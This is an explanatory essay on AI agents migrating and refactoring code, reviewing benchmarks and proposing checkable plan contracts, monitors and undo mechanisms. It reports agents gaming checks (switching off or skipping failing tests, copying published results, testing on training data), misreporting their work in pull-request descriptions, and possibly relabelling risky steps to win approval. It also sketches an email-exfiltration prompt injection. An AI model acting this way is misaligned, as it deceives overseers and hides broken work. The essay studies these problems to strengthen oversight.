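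An agent introduced a similar problem when it rewrote go-yaml, a library that reads settings files, from Go in Zig. The original recognises 2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z as a time, although it has a comma where most programs would write a decimal point. The Zig version treats it as ordinary text, so a program that sorts records by time could fail on a file it used to read.

In both cases the lost behaviour came from the old stack. The ChartMuseum code relied on its framework to read the label, and go-yaml relied on Go's standard library to read times. An agent that carefully translates every line of the project can still lose such behaviour, because the behaviour isn't in the project's code. That probably helps explain why so many runs of the language and framework tasks failed the fixed checks.

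Many runs came very close to passing every check. Of the 340 that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of their fixed checks and 36% passed at least 99.9%, but only 26% passed all of them. Across all 520 runs, 18 missed exactly one check. Hong and colleagues argue that a migration that passes 99.9% of its checks has still failed. Someone depends on the behaviour behind each failed check, and it doesn't help them if everything else works.

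This seems right about the percentage, but the percentage is a poor measure of how many people a fault affects. The address "/#/" is 0.005% of that task's checks, yet anyone who opens the site's front page gets the wrong address. In another task, five models failed one check out of 381, and the fault would have left the package's public web page blank. But a failed check can also be minor. One migrated version of the database SQLite left behind a temporary file that the original deletes, which many users would never notice. The benchmark's all-or-nothing rule treats these differences alike, while a team that has named its observers can sort them into faults and permitted differences.

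### How far to trust the verdicts

The audit depends on a language model's judgements, so Hong and colleagues compared them with people's. Two software researchers judged 156 runs from six tasks without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 140, or 89.7%. They would have agreed on about half by chance if both sides had assigned the same numbers of passes and failures at random.

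In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter than the people. Twelve of those 14 runs failed the fixed checks anyway, so the model's strictness prevented at most two runs from succeeding. In the other two disagreements, the model passed a run that the people would have failed, and a later stage caught both. On cmark, the task with the statement-by-statement copies, the model and the people disagreed about only one run in 26.

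The number of successes depends more on the verifiers. Two of the six ran on Claude Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the 88 migrations they examined. The other four ran on weaker models, and each found a difference in 22% to 26% of the migrations. Without the two strongest verifiers, 46 runs would have counted as successes instead of 28. Those 28 migrations may therefore contain differences that a stronger panel, or the same panel with more time, would find.

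Nobody knows how many of the fixed checks a good migration can pass, because Hong and colleagues didn't write a model solution for any task. They confirmed only that each original program passes its own checks. A perfect migration may not be possible for some of the 13 unsolved tasks.

### Agents that switch off failing tests

Researchers were already worried about agents skipping part of a migration. In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) had agents upgrade 228 Java projects from Java 8 to Java 17. None of the projects built on Java 17 at the start, so an agent had to change something to pass, but it could do so by deleting a failing test or a whole module it couldn't repair.

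May and colleagues therefore measured test coverage before and after each migration. To decide how large a drop to allow, they audited 50 attempts by hand. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 percentage points. Whenever coverage fell by more than 5 points, the agent had taken a shortcut, so they set the limit there.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79.8% of the projects to compile and 63.2% to pass their tests, but only 52.3% also kept their coverage. About a sixth of its migrations with passing tests failed on coverage alone. The true share of shortcuts was probably higher, because many shortcuts in the audit lowered coverage by less than 5 points and looked just like legitimate changes.

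Three examples illustrate these shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed one project's build settings so that two failing tests no longer ran. GPT-4.1 edited a failing test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java. The third case, from o3-mini, looks more like carelessness. After the upgrade, a program could no longer load the component that tracks order shipments. The program caught and logged the error, so the test passed, and the agent stopped there. Only the drop in coverage showed that the component no longer worked.

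These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and each attempted every project only once. The shortcuts are still worth checking for, because comparing the test files before and after the migration would not reveal the change to the build settings.

### What other benchmarks count as success

The success rate for the same Java upgrade can vary widely depending on what "migrate" means. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two levels of migration. In a "minimal" migration, the code has to build and pass its tests on Java 17, with no test missing or renamed. In a "maximal" migration, it also has to use the latest major versions of the outside libraries it depends on.

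An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved a minimal migration in 71.7% of 300 projects that Liu and colleagues had picked for their difficulty. The figure rose to 97.7% when they required only that the code compile. An agent that stops as soon as the program compiles would leave about a quarter of these projects unfinished or broken.

The same agent achieved a maximal migration in only 15.3% of cases when its instructions asked it just to migrate the project and make the tests pass. After Liu and colleagues added a sentence telling it to update all the libraries, the rate rose to 45.7%, and it reached 53.3% when the agent could also look up the current version numbers. Much of the original failure came from leaving this change condition out of the instructions.

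Two other benchmarks concern programs that train or run AI models. Researchers often write these in PyTorch, and moving them to JAX, a rival set of tools, means restructuring much of the code. A port can fake success by quietly calling PyTorch, so Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-Bench*, test each one on a machine where PyTorch is missing. They don't set a pass mark. A port's score is

**structure × (numbers + behaviour) / 2**

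where each part lies between 0 and 1. "Structure" covers the port's layout and its independence from PyTorch. "Numbers" measures how closely its calculations match the original's, and "behaviour" does the same for whole runs. A port with perfect structure, 0.9 for numbers and 0.5 for behaviour would score 0.7, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of ports succeeded.

The best ordinary set-up, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.676 over 63 tasks, while solutions written by the researchers scored 0.980. When Feng and colleagues told this agent to continue, its average fell to 0.628 and 22 of the 63 ports got worse. They also built a system that makes the agent run the original and the port side by side, list the differences and repair them. With the same model and the same extra round, this system raised the average from 0.632 to 0.706, and only 2 ports got worse. A version with different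 agent software scored 0.723, the highest in the study. The agents could already run the original without this system, but they seem to need a procedure that makes them do it.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *XStack*, also move PyTorch programs to JAX, but from the graphics chips most researchers use to Google's TPU chips. Training involves chance, so even two runs of the original program give slightly different results. Cai and colleagues therefore count a port as successful if it reaches the original's published result within a tolerance. For one small language model, they ran the unmodified program eight times and allowed a maximum error of 2.023, two standard deviations above the average of 1.989.

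A port can reach such a target for the wrong reasons. Two AI judges rejected 56 of the 102 results that hit the target. One agent had written the published number into its results next to its own, and another had tested its model on the data it was trained on. In 21 of the rejections, the agent had not cheated in this sense but had rebuilt code that it was supposed to leave alone during a second attempt. After a further check, 44 of 140 attempts passed. Claude Opus 5 passed 15 of 20, and it was also the agent that ran the original's full experiment and compared the results before submitting its port. GPT-5.6-sol estimated that one such run would take a few hours and submitted its port without running it.

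In an earlier trial on the original type of hardware, GPT-5.5 passed 116 of 117 checks on 12 programs. Cai and colleagues conclude that translating the code is nearly solved and that the new hardware causes most of the trouble. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with T2J-Bench, where agents also stayed on graphics chips but did much worse. The two tests used different programs, and the trial mainly compared individual calculations and outputs, whereas Feng and colleagues also scored whole training runs and gave the agents only three hours per task. Whether translation counts as solved seems to depend on how much of the programs' behaviour researchers compare.

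| Benchmark | Migration | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshBrew | Java 8 to Java 17 | The project compiles, its tests pass, and coverage falls by no more than 5 points | 52.3% |
| MigrationBench, minimal | Java 8 to Java 17 | The project builds and passes its tests, and no test is missing | 71.7% |
| MigrationBench, maximal | The same, with newer libraries | The same, and outside libraries are at their latest major version | 53.3% |
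| T2J-Bench | PyTorch to JAX | No pass mark; similarity to the original, with no credit for a port that needs PyTorch | 0.723 |
| XStack | PyTorch to JAX, on new hardware | The port reaches the published result, two AI judges accept it, and the original program can load the trained model | 75% |
| SWE Refactor Bench | A new language, framework, environment or set of build tools | The old stack is gone, every check passes, and six verifiers find no difference | 25% |

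### Newer models and large company migrations

The best models in these studies are no longer the newest. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a public ranking of models that rewrite programs in another language, Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 57.5% at the end of October. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 67.7%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 25% in SWE Refactor Bench, which has different tasks and rules. But the lead of ten to twelve points over Claude Opus 5 suggests that the August results understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

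How agents organise the work also matters. The system in *CodeMeepo* (2026) divides a migration among eight specialised roles and accepts a port only on evidence that its own agents did not write. If a comparison with the original finds a difference, the system revises the plan. On one program in everyday use, it passed all 105 tests, while a rival system passed 53.

Companies have also begun to publish accounts of large migrations. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub used agents to port the program behind its coding agent, which now consists of 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub made the move in 128 changes, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. That is an average of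 6,250 lines of Rust per change, far too much for a reviewer to check closely by reading, so GitHub must have relied heavily on the tests.

Writing the code can be the quick part of a migration. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes work on the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude models. Claude wrote a first version of the Rust core in about a week. Proving that it matched the old Python version was harder, because customers rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic used the old version as the reference, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences.

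Spotify uses an agent called Honk to make the same change across thousands of projects. In their talk *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026) recommend keeping the system that runs the tests separate from the agent.

To show how often its agents broke something, a company would have to publish how many requests got a different answer from the new version and how many faults its customers found after the switch. Line counts and completion times don't measure this. Companies are also more likely to write about migrations that went well. Still, their accounts show that agents can complete very large migrations with more support than the agents in SWE Refactor Bench had. The benchmark agents could also compare their work with the old version, but nobody split the task into smaller changes for them or reviewed the code along the way.

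### Hard tasks and ordinary ones

Benchmark designers look for difficult migrations, since easy ones don't separate good agents from bad ones. May and colleagues began with 6,554 Java projects that worked on Java 8 and discarded 4,808 (73%) because they already built on Java 17. Upgrading most of the projects therefore takes little or no work. May and colleagues warn against reading their success rates as an estimate for Java projects in general.

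For MigrationBench, Liu and colleagues ran the same agent on the 300 hard projects and on a sample of every eighteenth project from their full collection of 5,102. The agent achieved a maximal migration in 53.3% of the hard projects and 72.8% of the sample, so choosing difficult projects lowered the success rate by 19.5 points.

The higher figure comes with weaker evidence that the programs still behave the same. Half of the projects in the full collection have at most two tests, so an agent could change a lot in one of them without failing a test. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, ran more than 6,000 checks per task on average. Ordinary migrations are probably easier than the benchmark tasks, but their faults are harder to detect.

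A project's size explains only part of how hard it is to migrate. Nine of the 28 successes in SWE Refactor Bench came from its smallest project, an upload server with 803 lines, but six came from a project almost a hundred times as large, where agents only had to replace the build tools. No run passed every check on a 4,393-line library that had to move from Python to Go. Before handing a migration to an agent, a team may learn more by asking how much of the program's behaviour comes from the old stack than by counting lines.

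The test also made success less likely than it would be at work. Hong and colleagues gave each agent one attempt and never told it which checks it had failed. A team that had recorded such checks could send the failures back to the agent, and one that had failed only one check out of 21,769 might need just a few minutes to correct the address.

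## Writing AI plans with verbs that can be checked

A team can send failed checks back to an agent only if someone has decided what to check. The best time to decide is before the agent starts, and the plan is the natural place to record the decision.

The planner, usually an AI model, writes each step using a verb with an agreed contract wherever one fits the task, and fills in details such as the reference version, the observers and the permitted differences. An evaluator, either a person or another model, checks each contract for harm it would allow before approving the step. After the step, a checker that the agent can't edit compares the result with the reference version. If the check fails, the agent follows the response already named in the plan, such as going back to the old version.

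An evaluator can judge "move the 4,120 files on this list to the archive" much more easily than "tidy storage", because they can read the list instead of having to imagine everything an agent might regard as untidy.

### Four vague steps

Suppose an agent proposes this plan for the web shop: "Improve orders, move customers, tidy storage, speed up search." A planner can rewrite three of the four steps:

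| Vague step | Rewritten step | What must change | What must stay the same | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move customers | Migrate the customer records to the new database | The new database holds every record | Every field in the field map, and the old database itself | Compare the databases field by field, in both directions | The shop keeps using the old database, and the agent reports the records that differ |
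| Tidy storage | Move the files on the attached list to the archive | The listed files are in the archive and no longer in their old folders | The contents of the listed files, and every other file | Compare checksums of all files, listed or not, with ones taken beforehand | The agent moves the files back and stops |
| Speed up search | Make search faster without changing its results | 95% of searches finish within 200 milliseconds | The results of every search, and their order | Run a month of recorded searches and a set of random ones through both versions | The shop keeps the old search code |

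"Move customers" didn't specify whether the old records should stay. Under the contract, they stay, and deleting the old database becomes a later step that needs its own approval.

Writing the contract for the storage step requires knowing which files are clutter, so the planner first needs a read-only step: "List every file that no order, product or customer record refers to and that nobody has opened for a year." The evaluator can approve this step quickly because it changes nothing, and can then remove files from the list. Moving the files instead of deleting them also makes a mistake in the list easy to correct.

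No common verb means "make the code faster without changing its results", so the planner has to write that condition into the search step. If customers don't care about the order of equally good matches, the condition can allow that order to change.

"Improve orders" is hard to rewrite because it could mean a shorter order form, fewer failed payments or a clearer confirmation email, and each would need a different contract. The planner should flag the step as open-ended and ask the shop's owner what is wrong with orders now. It shouldn't guess, because a precise contract for the wrong job looks more trustworthy than a vague step. If the owner says customers have to type their address twice, the step becomes "remove the second address field from the order form", which somebody can check.

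If the owner only wants ideas, the step stays open-ended but can still have limits. The agent might work for two hours on a copy of the order pages, without access to stored orders or prices, and then write a proposal. The evaluator approves those limits, and a person judges the proposal.

### Verbs that other software relies on

The web has long used verbs with built-in promises. Every request from a browser to a server starts with one, such as GET or DELETE, under a set of rules called HTTP. The current standard, RFC 9110, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), calls a verb "safe" if it is essentially read-only, and "idempotent" if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. If s is the state of the server and a(s) is its state after the request, the two promises are roughly

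**safe: a(s) = s**

**idempotent: a(a(s)) = a(s)**

"Set the price to 10" is idempotent because repeating it leaves the price at 10, while repeating "raise the price by 1" raises the price again. According to Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods*, GET is safe and idempotent, PUT and DELETE are idempotent but not safe, and POST, which websites often use for placing orders, is neither. An idempotent request can still do harm, since deleting an order once is enough to lose it.

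Software relies on the guarantees built into HTTP verbs. If the reply to a GET request gets lost, a browser can resend the request, but repeating a POST request might charge a customer twice. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) proposes a new verb for requests that would otherwise use POST. QUERY is defined as safe and idempotent, so software can repeat a QUERY request automatically.

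The promise still depends on whoever programmed the server. A careless programmer could make every "delete" link on a page work through GET, and a search engine that followed the links would then delete everything on the page.

Agents run into the same problem when they retry a step. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks, such as renewing a subscription, and ran each task twice. In one run, everything worked. In the other, the server carried out the request but its confirmation was lost, so the agent saw an error. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of 2,880 trials without the fault, but they repeated only 46.7% of those successes with the fault. When the software around the agent simply retried, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

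The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the server detect a repeat. Keys eliminated duplicates in the three of the 12 tasks whose servers checked them. The other servers ignored the keys, so across all tasks the share of trials with duplicates fell only to 45.4%. The main study used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with larger commercial ones.

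### Hints and labels

Providers of tools for AI agents can now make similar promises. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project maintains a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. Under this standard, a provider can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world", meaning it interacts with outside systems. The program running the agent can then skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

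An unmarked tool is assumed to be able to change things, and to be possibly destructive and unsafe to repeat. The same default would suit plans, so an evaluator could treat a step without a contract as the riskiest kind.

The project calls all these marks hints, because a dishonest provider can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Its developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, says programs should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers. The project suggests that anyone proposing a new mark ask, "Is it a hint or a contract?" If a mark is useful only when it's true, something other than the mark has to enforce it. For example, a read-only step in a plan could run under an account without permission to write.

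Programmers who follow the Conventional Commits convention also start each description of a code change with a type, such as "feat" for a new feature or "fix" for a bug fix. "Refactor" is an optional type with almost no consequences. By default it doesn't affect the program's version number, and programmers can mark any type of change, including a refactoring, as one that breaks other people's programs.

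Apache's *Contributing Info* defines the label as "A code change that neither fixes a bug nor adds a feature". This definition doesn't require the change to preserve existing behavior, so an agent could correctly apply the label to a change that removes a feature or rewords the log line that triggers the shop's alerts.

### How often descriptions mismatch the code

One objection to the whole proposal is that a label is only a claim and may not match the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) by five coding agents. The description clearly mismatched the code in 406 of them (1.7%). Among refactorings, the figure was 54 of 1,553 (3.5%).

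The researchers also sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched pull requests by type of fault. Across all tasks, the most common fault was a description that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Among refactorings, it was understated scope (40.5%), where the description left out significant changes. This is risky when reviewers approve refactorings quickly, because the omitted changes are the ones that most need review.

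The 3.5% is not the share of refactorings that changed behaviour, because nobody ran the code. The measure is a score:

**0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type**

"Scope" compares the description's length with the amount of code changed. "File types" measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentioned, such as tests, and "task type" measures whether the wording suits the kind of task. A description that says "refactor the billing module" could score well even if the change made every invoice wrong.

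The score also misclassifies some pull requests. Two researchers judged a sample of 600 by hand. Of those the score had flagged, 74.2% were real mismatches, and it had flagged only 54.8% of all the mismatches in the sample. It can penalise a short but accurate description of a large change, which may explain part of the higher rate for refactorings.

The objection is therefore correct, and it's the reason for having a separate checker. But an agent that describes its work as "refactoring" at least makes a claim that one counterexample can disprove, whereas no test can show that it was wrong to call its work "improving" something.

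A planner might also relabel risky work. If evaluators readily approve "copy" and "refactor", a planner trained to get its plans approved could learn to use those words for other operations, even without anything like an intention to deceive. It could also use the right verb but weaken the contract, for example by leaving out an observer or adding a long list of permitted differences.

A standard contract for each verb, which the planner can't edit, would make it harder to use a safe-sounding verb for a riskier job. The planner would have to list every departure from the standard, and the evaluator could concentrate on those. The contract could also set the agent's permissions. An agent approved to "copy" a folder would get read-only access to it, so a planner that used "copy" for a riskier job would gain no extra access.

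### Contracts that software enforces

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, tested a system close to this proposal on agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop, and on agents that work with files and documents. Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition. There are also rules about the order of actions, such as checking that a customer hasn't already flown before cancelling a reservation. The system works like this:

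1. A language model writes a plan in a small formal language. It can use ready-made procedures such as "cancel" and "refund", each with its own contract. The contract for "cancel" guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the rules don't allow that, unchanged.
2. Before the agent does anything, a proof tool called Dafny checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the model gets the reason and tries again.
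3. While the agent works, a monitor checks each action and blocks any that would break a rule. The plan then shows the agent which actions are still open to it.

Across 207 tasks and four models, the agents never broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the shop tasks. Under the best alternative system, it completed 56.0% and 46.5%, respectively, without a violation. The monitor blocked the same violations that the researchers counted, which makes their absence less surprising. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

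The researchers then added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini and an unchecked plan, the agent broke a rule in 26% of tasks. Checking the plan beforehand reduced this to 20%, adding the ready-made procedures didn't change it, and adding the monitor reduced it to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 46%, 44%, 42% and zero. Approving a good plan prevented few violations by itself, since an agent can depart from the plan.

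The ready-made procedures also helped plans pass the check. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed number of attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. A set of named actions with known contracts seems to make it easier for a model to write a plan that passes, which is the best evidence here for giving planners a fixed vocabulary.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes contracts that can both block an agent's actions and grade a finished run. Each contract separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. For example, an agent may have to keep refunds within an authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid limits. If that service fails, the agent is not at fault under the contract.

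Contracts can also require something to happen eventually, such as a response to every refund request. A monitor can't report a violation of this requirement while the agent is still working, because the response may still come. A plan with such requirements needs a check at the end as well as during the work.

### Undoing a step

In the rewritten plan, every response to a failed check relies on being able to go back. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repair cloud services and undo repairs that don't work. They measure the severity of a failure as

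**µ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × lost capacity**

where the w's are weights. An agent records the state of the system, runs a batch of up to 20 commands and measures µ again. If µ is the same or lower, the repair stays. Otherwise, another agent restores the recorded state. The severity at the end of a batch can therefore never be higher than it was at the start. Chen and colleagues call this "transactional no-regression".

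The severity, µ, can still rise during a batch. In one example, a repair raises µ from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the repair. In another, a faulty repair raises µ from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Customers would see the system at severity 30, even though its other agents never do.

With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the system solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one set of tests. It solved only 2 with a single attempt, and 3 when it could try again but not undo the failed attempt first, so trying again helped mainly when the agent started from a clean state. On another set it solved 9 of 18, but in eight problems it benefited from a test flaw that made the simulated fault disappear when the agent restarted the failing part. Both sets were small and used simulated systems. Some cloud companies already use agents for such work, but according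 to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), every report of production use comes from the company that built the agent.

"No worse than before" is a weaker promise than "the same as before", but it could suit an open-ended step. If the shop's owner lets an agent try changes to the order form, the contract could require the agent to undo any change if more orders fail after it. But the measure has to include everything the owner cares about. A shorter form that no longer asks for a phone number might reduce failed orders but leave couriers unable to phone customers.

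The guarantee also assumes that undoing works perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore reject irreversible commands or replace them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. This doesn't help with effects outside the system. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) explains that such effects need a compensating action. An agent can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer has still seen it. Steps with outside effects belong as late in a plan as possible, after the checks on all earlier steps.

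*DART* (2026) argues that being able to save and restore data isn't enough when other work already depends on the result. For example, if an agent has rebuilt the shop's search index from the migrated customer records, undoing the migration leaves the index out of date. The plan should therefore specify which later steps the agent must also undo or repeat.

### When every step passes and the plan fails

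Mraz and colleagues give an example in which four agents refactor Django, a framework for building websites. One agent removes an outdated option from a central component, and the other three update the code that uses it. All four complete their tasks, but the combined program fails its tests. One part of the program still reads a value that the first agent deleted, and two agents edited the same test file, so one overwrote the other's work.

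They propose recording each step's "footprint", meaning everything it reads and writes. Two steps conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, and the plan has to order them and include a check that they fit together. In their tests on this task, running the steps one after another caused no errors. Running some at the same time saved about 40% of the time but broke the program. When they gave the failed plan back to the planner, it found the missing dependencies, and the repaired plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the steps one by one.

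The web shop's plan has a similar problem. Suppose staff use the search page to look up customers, and the search code reads the old customer database. The migration passes its check because every record matches. The search step passes because both versions of the code give the same results from the old database. Then someone deletes the old database, as planned, and staff can't find any customers.

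A series of steps is guaranteed to preserve an invariant f only if every step preserves that same f, and here each step preserved a different one. The plan therefore needs an f for the whole shop. It could cover whether a customer can register, search, order and receive an invoice, and whether staff can find that customer afterwards. The checker should test this after every step. Footprints would also have helped, because the search code reads what the last step deletes.

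A combination of tools can be dangerous even when each one works correctly. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a tool that searches emails, whose safety depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent can also read text from strangers and send messages out, a stranger can hide instructions in that text and trick the agent into sending them private emails. An evaluator who approves the reading, searching and sending steps separately could miss this risk.

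### Changes, costs and bad ideas

Unlike refactoring or backing up, much useful work has to change behaviour. Contracts can cover this work too if the change condition describes the new behaviour and the preservation condition covers the rest. A contract for "fix the rounding of tax" could list the invoices that should change, give their correct amounts, and require all other invoices to stay the same. The planner should still choose the verb to fit the goal. If evaluators score a plan by how many of its verbs imply preservation, planners will have a reason to avoid necessary changes.

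Checks also take time and money. He and colleagues spent a few hours writing and checking the rules for each set of tasks. On the airline tasks, their system cost $0.80 per task with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $0.32 without it. On the file and document tasks, it lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

But on those file and document tasks, Opus completed 18.6% with the system and 30.2% without it, counting completions that involved violations. With the system off, it completed only 11.6% without a violation. Whether the checks were worth it depends on how much harm the violations would have done. A plan can account for this by giving a layout change a check that takes seconds and a migration a check that takes all night.

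No check can show that a step was a good idea. An agent could refactor a module that the shop is about to delete, or migrate every customer without error to a database that costs twice as much and is no better. Each step therefore needs a stated reason as well as a contract, and somebody has to judge that reason. An evaluator who spends less time guessing what an agent might break should have more time to judge the reasons.

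### Whether the verb itself makes a difference

These studies don't establish whether agents behave differently when a plan uses "refactor" instead of "improve". Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with finished code, and He and colleagues tested rules and monitors. Dristi and Dwyer came closer to answering the question and found no real difference between "optimize" and "simplify", but neither verb implies that anything must be preserved. When Liu and colleagues added one sentence about libraries, the share of complete migrations tripled, which suggests that spelling out a condition matters, whatever the verb.

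An experiment could separate the two effects. Agents would get the same programs and the same goal, that no function should be longer than fifty lines, in four versions of the instructions:

| | No contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve" | "Improve this program so that no function is longer than fifty lines" | The same, plus the observers, inputs and permitted differences |
| "Refactor" | "Refactor this program so that no function is longer than fifty lines" | The same, plus the observers, inputs and permitted differences |

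Afterwards, the researchers would run the old and new versions of each program on inputs the agents had never seen. They would count how many programs behaved differently, how many met the goal and how many lines the agents changed. The number of lines matters because an agent told to "refactor" might break fewer programs only because it changed less code. The programs should have no known bugs, since an agent told to "improve" one could reasonably change its behavior by fixing them.

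If 20% of programs changed behaviour under one wording and 15% under another, a small pilot could easily miss the difference. The researchers would need about 900 independent attempts per wording for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

The wording could also help evaluators even if it doesn't affect agents. To test this, researchers could plant a dangerous step in some plans, write each plan both vaguely and with contracts, and give evaluators equal time for each version. The researchers would then count the dangerous steps evaluators caught and the harmless plans they rejected. Some contracts should omit an important observer, such as the script that searches the billing log, because a familiar verb and a neat table might make evaluators less careful.
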